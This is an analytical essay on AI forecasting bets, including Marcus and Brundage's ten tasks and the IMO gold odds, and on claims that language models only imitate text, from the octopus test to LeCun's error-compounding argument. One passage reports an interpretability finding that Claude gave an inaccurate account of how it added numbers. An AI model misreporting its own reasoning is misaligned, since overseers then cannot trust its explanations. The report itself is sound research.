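Barnett had earlier taken the skeptical side of a bet himself. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would be reached by January 1, 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, records that the milestones included scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The two paid up early. Barnett explained his mistake more specifically than any of the other losers did. He said, in a statement Manifold also carries, that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he hadn't noticed that past trends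 already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

### Scott Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a complicated description but got the relationships between them wrong. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. A commenter called Vitor thought the model failed because it lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as AGI.

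They bet $100 on it, on terms that Alexander sets out in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each:

1. a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder
2. an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
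4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, llama and basketball images as correct. He was lenient about the basketball image, accepting the robot as a farmer because it had a small hat. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the same images, of which they passed only the cat. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

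People who followed the bet were also too optimistic. By Alexander's account, prediction markets gave a 62% chance that Chen would pass some model during 2023. The forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) reached 90%. In January 2024, Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that no model had passed. DALL-E 3 did best, with two prompts out of five. This also counted against Alexander's 2022 prediction on Astral Codex Ten that a DALL-E 3 "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all these problems in a year or two.

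On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o image generator got all five prompts right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor conceded but objected to Alexander adjusting the terms, claiming victory, retracting the claim, apologising for it and claiming victory again, all without asking him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

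Soon after agreeing to the terms, Vitor had also commented under a post by Marcus (2022) that taking the best of ten images made the AI's job too easy. A model that gets each scene right in only one image out of ten has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of producing at least one correct image in a batch. Its chance of doing so on three or more of the five prompts, enough to win the bet, is 77%. Alexander reports that the winning model got all five right on the first try, so the extra images didn't affect the result.

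In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won but disputed what the win showed. He objected that a company could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and that GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of figures that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. The second objection is stronger, because Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a scene outside the five public prompts, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander had also ended his victory post with a harder prompt that the model got wrong. These results fit a model that handles a few relations between objects but fails as the details multiply or when they contradict ordinary anatomy.

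Vitor's underlying claim about world models is still unresolved, but models no longer show the failure he offered as its clearest sign. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that clear counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Like his earlier offer to find errors in GPT-4, this bet wouldn't show whether models had become more reliable.

### Odds on an Olympiad gold medal

In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, said at least 16%. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. They staked no money.

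Christiano had started below 4% for gold. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in a note on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Solving four or five problems can be enough for gold, and some years have several problems that suit a machine. Superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) were even more doubtful, and the section on surveys covers their odds.

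He also wrote down in advance what a gold medal would do to his other beliefs, which almost nobody does. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1$$

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, about an eighth of a bit. If one did, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, enough for an onlooker who had trusted them equally to favour him 2 to 1. A commenter thought that shift far too large, as neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano basically agreed. He saw the bet mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They had wanted to bet on something closer to their real disagreement, whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden, but couldn't find a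 question that would resolve in time.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. One reader doubted that OpenAI's result met the exact standard, but according to a comment under Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed that the Manifold question should resolve "yes". He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither system did that year; both solved five problems and missed the sixth. He had said that a gold without the hardest problems should raise his probability for 2040 by somewhat less than solving them would. That probability should therefore have risen from 25% to somewhere below 40%, before counting any other news since 2022.

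### What the odds and the judge tell you

Someone who risks *L* to win *W* breaks even if they win with probability *L/(L + W)*, which is 50% at even stakes. Caplan, Vitor, Barnett and Besiroglu all took even stakes, and none had offered the other side better odds, so their bets committed them only to thinking that they were more likely right than wrong. Losing such a bet may change an onlooker's views very little.

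Christiano's loss is more informative because he published a low probability. Yudkowsky's was also low, so the medal counts against Christiano by only a factor of two relative to Yudkowsky. One trader on Manifold said he had bet the question down from 58% to 40% soon after it opened. Relative to those prices, the medal counts against Christiano by a factor of five to seven.

The choice of judge matters, since Alexander, acting in good faith in 2022, counted three passes on the same images where Chen's staff counted one. Exams that Caplan hasn't written yet are also a better test than five sentences that have been on the internet for three years. A third approach is to use numbers that neither side controls. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes an offer by the writer Freddie deBoer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by unemployment,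 GDP, wages and inequality. DeBoer chose these measures so that nobody could keep redefining AGI. But such a bet tests claims about economic effects, so Alexander could lose it and still be right about what AI can do.

### Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against that date, and other backers raised the offer to $500,000. Marcus (2022), writing in Fortune with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, required AI to pass at least three of five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

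Musk never publicly accepted Marcus's earlier challenge. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again, to a bet Marcus would have won. An investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

Marcus might well have lost the first bet. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, according to figures listed beside Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On the same page, forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning the Brundage bet. The two forecasts are consistent because the Brundage bet has a higher bar, harder tasks and two years less to run.

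### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Miles Brundage and Marcus signed their bet on December 30, 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The bet puts less financial pressure on them than these odds suggest, because both pledged to donate their full amount whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charities.

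A panel that both men accept will judge the bet, with wide discretion. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. The bet doesn't allow a completely separate system for each task. The panel doesn't have to rule before the end of 2027, so no task has officially been met yet. Marcus's own count at the end of 2025 was no more than four, and possibly none.

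| Task | Standing in late 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Disputed | Tools answer questions about videos; Marcus denied in 2025 that this solved his similar 2014 challenge |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met, but not formally tested | Metaculus forecasters in January 2025 gave 99% for this before 2030 |
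| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries to New York Times standard without obvious hallucinations | Disputed | Models write fluently but still make confident errors |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Not tested directly | The interactive ARC puzzles, which the section on François Chollet covers, come closest |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Not tested on these terms | None that measures both persuasiveness and accuracy |
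| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Disputed | Anthropic's report that Claude built a chat app alone in over 30 hours, which doesn't show that the app was bug-free |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not tested | None |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, likewise | Not tested | None |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, likewise | Disputed | The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude |
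| 10. Translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Not tested on these terms | The same claimed proof, written in Lean |

The evidence for the novel task is weak because it comes from a forecast, not a test. The discussion of the film task shows what a proper test would need. In the comments under Alexander's victory post, Marcus said that nobody had met his 2014 challenge to build a program that can watch any TV show and answer questions about it. A reader replied that YouTube now has a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, but had no figures on its accuracy. Another said that a model could repeat fans' explanations of a famous series from Reddit, so only an unpublished script would do, and that a transcript leaves out the acting. A test could avoid most of these problems by using a film and a novel released that week, with questions from people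 who had just finished them and answers marked blind.

Some of the conditions are stricter than they look. Human teams rarely write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, so the judges will have to decide how literally to take "bug-free". Marcus and Brundage eased the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in the formal libraries, or close to them, and the suggested test requires a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass this test only 36% of the time.

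Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the Pulitzer book, the Oscar screenplay and the Nobel discovery. One reader complained that these three tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The discovery now looks like his best chance. If the Riemann proof holds up, the judges will have to decide how much of it was Claude's own work, and whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery when there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

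## The claim that language models only imitate text

Some skeptics think a win for AI in bets like these proves little, because a language model only imitates its training text. This argument combines a claim about capability (imitation will fail on some kind of task), a claim about mechanism (the network stores statistics about words and has no model of the things they describe) and a claim about meaning (the words mean nothing to the system, however well it performs).

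No test result can refute the meaning claim if its supporters define meaning as something that text doesn't contain. Critics have restated the argument several times since 2020, with a different mix of the three claims each time.

### The octopus test

The best-known version of the argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), whose title refers to natural language understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, argued that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. For them, understanding an expression meant working out, from the words and the context, what the speaker intended.

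They illustrated this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O starts with no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O gets lonely, cuts B off and starts answering A itself.
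4. Small talk goes well. A mentions a pretty sunset, and O says that it reminds him of lava lamps.
5. A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O replies, "Cool idea! Great job!"
6. An angry bear chases A, who has only sticks and asks what to do. O doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller explain the successes in steps 4 and 5 by arguing that A supplies all the meaning. She expects messages to make sense, so she finds sense in them. *Neural language models*, a set of University of Washington course slides that Bender used after ChatGPT came out, includes her 2020 talk. GPT-2 wrote O's lines for the bear scene. After A says that all she has is a stick, one run produced "The bear is chasing me!" and another produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

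The story makes failure seem inevitable partly because O has read only the messages between two people, who had never mentioned a bear. A language model is trained on text by millions of people describing bears, sticks, rope and how hard one must hit an animal to hurt it. The story doesn't settle whether that much text can replace experience.

### Arithmetic, bears and Java

In the appendices, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and none of its five continuations was right. They made a testable forecast, writing that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM".

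The claim about "any pure LM" was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, got 100% of two-digit additions and 80% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI also searched the training data for its three-digit addition problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 hadn't memorised the answers. The ability came with size, since the version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right. The full GPT-3 still solved only 21% of slightly longer problems such as 9 × (7 + 5).

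The bear test is harder to score. Gwern, who later judged Alexander's picture bet, gave GPT-3 the bear prompts and got reasonable advice after some coaxing. The language researcher Julian Michael, reviewing the debate in *To Dissect an Octopus*, didn't think this counted for much. GPT-3's training data probably included the National Park Service's advice on bears, while the scene was meant to show B coping with something new. The objection is fair, but it changes the test from giving good advice to giving good advice that nobody has written down before.

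Bender and Koller's third example was the programming language Java. They thought a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never shown a program running, obviously couldn't predict what a given program would output, because code doesn't show what the machine is supposed to do with it. Other researchers pointed out that code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted this, but replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them, which would be a form of partial grounding (a link between words and the world).

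Michael disagreed. He argued that a model predicting the next token after "assertEquals(f(x)," has to work out f(x) to predict well, and that nobody needs to tell it the line is special. His argument is convincing, but nobody has run the experiment as described. Today's models do predict what short programs will output, but their training data includes web pages that show code next to its results.

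### Can anything refute the claim about meaning?

Readers disagree about whether the octopus story is a forecast. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads it as a forecast that harder questions would necessarily expose the shallow understanding of a system like GPT-4. Koller supported this reading during the 2020 conference, when he said that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the octopus. But Bender said the story was meant to show what is missing from a language model's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A wasn't really the point.

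Even as a forecast, the claim is very weak. It is that a text-only system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, but the test isn't specified, so no number of passed tests could refute it. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Bender and Koller's own position is that a system dealing only with form fails to understand meaning by definition, and the octopus story illustrates this. The paper argues that the story, used as a test of understanding, has severe drawbacks similar to those of Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation.

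*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) traces the disagreement to the word "understanding", which has several meanings. It argues that text is obviously enough to learn structural knowledge, and that acting in the world obviously takes a body and motor skills as well. The paper also questions the setup of the octopus story, since an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already know something about communication.

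Michael offers a better way to think about the problem. Suppose O has never seen a colour but knows from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out. O swims ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "vivid" look like. O can now pick out lavender without having been shown it, so it must have learned part of the word's meaning from the messages.

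Bender accepted at the conference that someone with such a "toe hold" could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and get a long way. So the disagreement is partly about how big the toehold has to be. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested a small one. They showed GPT-3 a few examples of words for directions or colours, paired with grids or numerical colour codes, and it could often apply related words that they hadn't shown it. It did much worse when they scrambled the world so that the relations between the words no longer held. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned the relations from text and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grids or colour codes.

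### Stochastic parrots

In March 2021 Bender made the argument again with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two others in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about other matters, such as prejudice in training data and data sets too large for anyone to document. Its famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from a passage describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, without reference to meaning.

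"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claimed that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's mind, and that "It can't have been", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a claim about mechanism, inferred from the data without looking inside a network. The inference is weak because statisticians routinely recover hidden variables from data that never mentions them. Researchers have to check whether a language model does so.

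"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did cite evidence for its statement that no language understanding takes place when models do well on comprehension tests. In one well-known case, Niven and Kao (2019) had found that BERT, a Google language model, came close to untrained people on a test of argument comprehension by relying on words that happened to go with the right answers. When they added a mirrored copy of each question, with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed, those words went equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT fell to chance. BERT had been exploiting a flaw in the test. But "Stochastic Parrots" generalised this to say that models with hundreds of billions of parameters "cheat" their way through such tests, which makes it hard to tell what result it would accept as evidence of understanding.

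Michael tells a story that shows why this suspicion is both reasonable and dangerous. Leora Morgenstern helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a test of common sense based on ambiguous pronouns. At a 2015 meeting, someone asked her what it would mean if a statistical system passed, and she said it would mean that "the WSC is not the test we thought it was". She was right, since researchers later found flaws that made the test easier than intended, and models scored above 90% while still failing other tests of understanding. But anyone who explains away every test result this way can never learn anything from a test.

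The description of language models as stitching together text from their training data fits the evidence badly. Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, wrote sentences with grammatical structures that appear in no sentence of its training data. But GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, and these models used new pairs of adjacent words less often than people do. So the models copied some text, but they also did a lot of recombination that the word "parrot" doesn't suggest.

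### Chomsky's sentence

Noam Chomsky, whose nativist theory of language Marcus had defended against GPT-2, brought the argument to a much larger audience in March 2023 with a New York Times essay written with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* used the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as an example. English speakers understand it to mean that John is too stubborn for other people to reason with, but the essay argued that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that John won't talk to other people.

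Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT the same day. In *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, a user asked what it means, and ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. That fits the correct reading, though it doesn't make explicit who is talking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also tested the sentence for his reply, *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He thought ChatGPT decided from context whether the words were a whole sentence or part of a longer one, much as he would. He found it bizarre that Chomsky hadn't checked.

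Two readers' trials of a single sentence are weak evidence about syntax. A proper test would use many new sentences of the same form and ask, for example, who is dancing in "Bill is too boring to dance with." But Chomsky offered only one example, and because he wrote "may well," even a clear success doesn't strictly refute him.

Chomsky also made a claim that is much easier to test, that people can learn only certain kinds of language while these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-type models on English and on altered versions of it, such as English with the words shuffled or with verb endings placed by counting words. The models learned the altered languages less well than English, although the gap was small for some of the milder changes. "Equal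 facility" is therefore wrong, at least for these models and languages. The result doesn't refute the essay's larger point, that language models don't learn the way children do. Aaronson accepts that point, and thinks the models have shed light on only one part of human language, the part that predicts what comes next.

### Better forecasts of where imitation fails

The most useful version of the argument predicts a pattern of errors. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. They used Bayes' rule:

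$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

A shift cipher replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one sentence can produce a given coded message, so $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, and how common the sentence is, $P(\text{output})$, makes no difference. But a model that applies the cipher only approximately might assign the coded message a probability 20 times higher given the correct sentence than given a similar sentence that is 100 times more common. It would then rate the common sentence 5 times more probable than the correct one.

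GPT-4 behaved as McCoy and colleagues predicted, decoding 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When they tested o1 in 2024, it did far better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The prediction held despite a big improvement in ability, unlike most capability claims in this debate. It doesn't imply a ceiling, since a model could keep getting better at everything while remaining slightly worse at unusual things.

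Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) made a related claim in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways, so teachers can test students with a few questions, and a student who explains a concept well can usually apply it. The researchers tested whether this is also true of models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

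Across seven models, 94% of the definitions were correct. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, its error rate in classifying examples was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. This is good evidence that a correct definition from those models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, since most of the seven weren't reasoning models. People also recite definitions they can't apply, so comparing the models with people requires human scores on the same questions.

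### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple claimed that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. They noticed that models did worse on AIME 2025, an American school competition, than on the 2024 paper, although people had done better on it. So they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

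- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing: get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
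- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point the reasoning models started to think for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

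*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon followed. Alex Lawsen acknowledged that Claude Opus wrote most of it. It raised three objections. The scoring did not distinguish models that couldn't solve a puzzle from models that declined to write out a huge answer. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but each follows a simple rule. Lawsen later said that he had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained errors, but these objections are worth checking on their merits.

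The output limit matters only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, so the limit can't explain the collapse directly. The models may still have stopped early because the answer would be long, which would fit their shorter reasoning near the collapse.

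Unsolvable puzzles also explain little of the models' failure. With a three-seat boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so it was a mistake to mark models wrong on those puzzles. But Claude failed with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, even though it could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the internet has few worked examples of the larger crossings. This contrast between the two puzzles is the study's best evidence for the imitation view, and it resembles what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers.

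A sudden collapse isn't good evidence of missing ability, however. Suppose a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.8% of the time. It will solve seven disks (127 moves) 78% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 13% of the time and 12 disks almost never. People writing out a thousand moves by hand would also make mistakes, and the study had no human comparison. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they wrote one. The study does show that these models were unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools. That matters for forecasts about work where models can't use tools or check their steps, but it isn't a general limit on reasoning.

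### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers have tested the mechanism claim most cleanly with board games. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal next moves almost without error. It could in principle have done this either by memorising openings or by learning the rules, so Li and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

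Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify what is on each square of an Othello board from the internal activity of a network trained to predict moves. The probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. They then edited that activity so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could reach it. This causal test showed that the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it is trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white.

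Othello is a tiny world, and models learn larger ones less completely. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, much worse than a driver with a real map would have done.

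For commercial models, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal feature for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers swapped in the feature for California, it answered Sacramento. When it wrote rhyming couplets, it often chose a rhyme word before starting the second line. Another finding partly supported the skeptics. Claude added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done it, it imitated human explanations and described the carrying method that schools teach.

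*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) bears directly on the octopus thought experiment. It reports that the internal representations of language models trained on text and of vision models trained on images line up closely after a simple linear transformation. Similar results hold for sound and for brain recordings. If so, text has taught the language model much of the structure that pictures teach the vision model. Fitting such a transformation normally requires matched pairs of words and images, so some pairs are probably still needed, though perhaps only a few.

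### What Bender and Mitchell reply

These findings don't affect Bender's definition of meaning, which depends on a speaker's intention. A pattern inside a network corresponds to an Othello board because a researcher who knows Othello can interpret it that way, not because the pattern expresses an intention. Bender was still teaching the octopus argument after ChatGPT came out, and in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she still described chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

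Bender's position is consistent, but the arithmetic forecast failed, and the Othello result undermines the argument that a network can't contain a model of something its training text never shows. The remaining claim is about the word "meaning" and can't be tested. It doesn't imply a date for AGI, since a system that means nothing by its words could still do most jobs. Developers also now train leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller recommended tasks that ground language in reality and interaction, so their argument applies less clearly to these models than to GPT-3. Yann LeCun's objection to learning from text alone, covered in the next section, does predict specific failures.

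Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts more of the evidence. In February 2025 she argued that the Othello network might be relying on a large collection of local rules about squares, a "bag of heuristics", instead of a compact model of the game. This claim can be tested, because a network that relies on such rules should fail when conditions change, as the taxi network did.

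Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did nearly as well as before, while the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it was allowed to run code. Researchers can have this argument without first settling what understanding is, and they can test a new model on the same puzzles in an afternoon.

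## Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun also thinks text leaves out too much, but unlike Bender he has named things that language models would fail to do as a result. LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he spent about twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta. In 2019, as Marcus recalls in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, LeCun dismissed Marcus's complaints about language models as a "rear-guard battle". By 2022 LeCun was making similar complaints.

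### An object on a table

LeCun gave his best-known example in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. Everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even a "GPT 5000". He compared the idea to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense facts by hand, which he considered hopeless.

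This claim is unusually easy to check because it names a task and rules out text-trained models of every size. It soon proved false, as the text-only GPT-3 had solved Marcus and Davis's problem of the table and the doorway by June 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 reasoned about such physical situations with ease a year after LeCun's prediction. GPT-4 is an imperfect test, because OpenAI also trained it on images and the interview had been online for a year. But current models still answer correctly when someone swaps the table for a tray on a moving trolley.

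LeCun may have been right that no book states the rule, but he was wrong to infer that text doesn't contain the information. People write about waiters with trays, knocked tables and spilled coffee, and movers who clear a desk before they shift it. A network can better predict the next word in thousands of such passages if it represents what happens to objects when the thing they rest on moves.

LeCun kept his conclusion but changed his examples. In June 2023, according to Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023), he told a Paris conference that AI trained on language models couldn't learn to load a dishwasher. In an October post, LeCun (2023) wrote that these models had very limited reasoning and planning abilities, which more size and data would not fix. He didn't mention the table in either statement. Loading a dishwasher is also a different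 kind of test, because it requires acting in the world, while the table question only requires knowing about it. LeCun could reasonably have clearly conceded that he had underestimated what text teaches and argued that action was the real gap, with little damage to his position.

### Why he thought errors would pile up

LeCun's second argument is about how language models write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they choose one token, add it to the text, and choose the next token in light of everything so far. In a 2023 Twitter thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he let *e* be the probability that any given token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

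$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This falls exponentially with length:

| Error rate per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 0.67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |

A thousand tokens is around 750 words, and a reasoning model may write well over 10,000 tokens before it answers a hard question. With one error per 1,000 tokens, it would finish a 10,000-token answer correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer it can finish with the same chance of being correct. LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate but said it could never remove the problem, so developers would need models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

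The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions that *e* is the same everywhere, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one.

LeCun's formula is too pessimistic if the error rate varies between tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half its tasks and errs once per 500 tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but it gets about 50% of 10,000-token answers right, because it completes all the easy ones. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this pattern much better than LeCun's formula. If failures on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon came from a fixed, independent risk of error, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. This happened on about two-thirds of the tasks.

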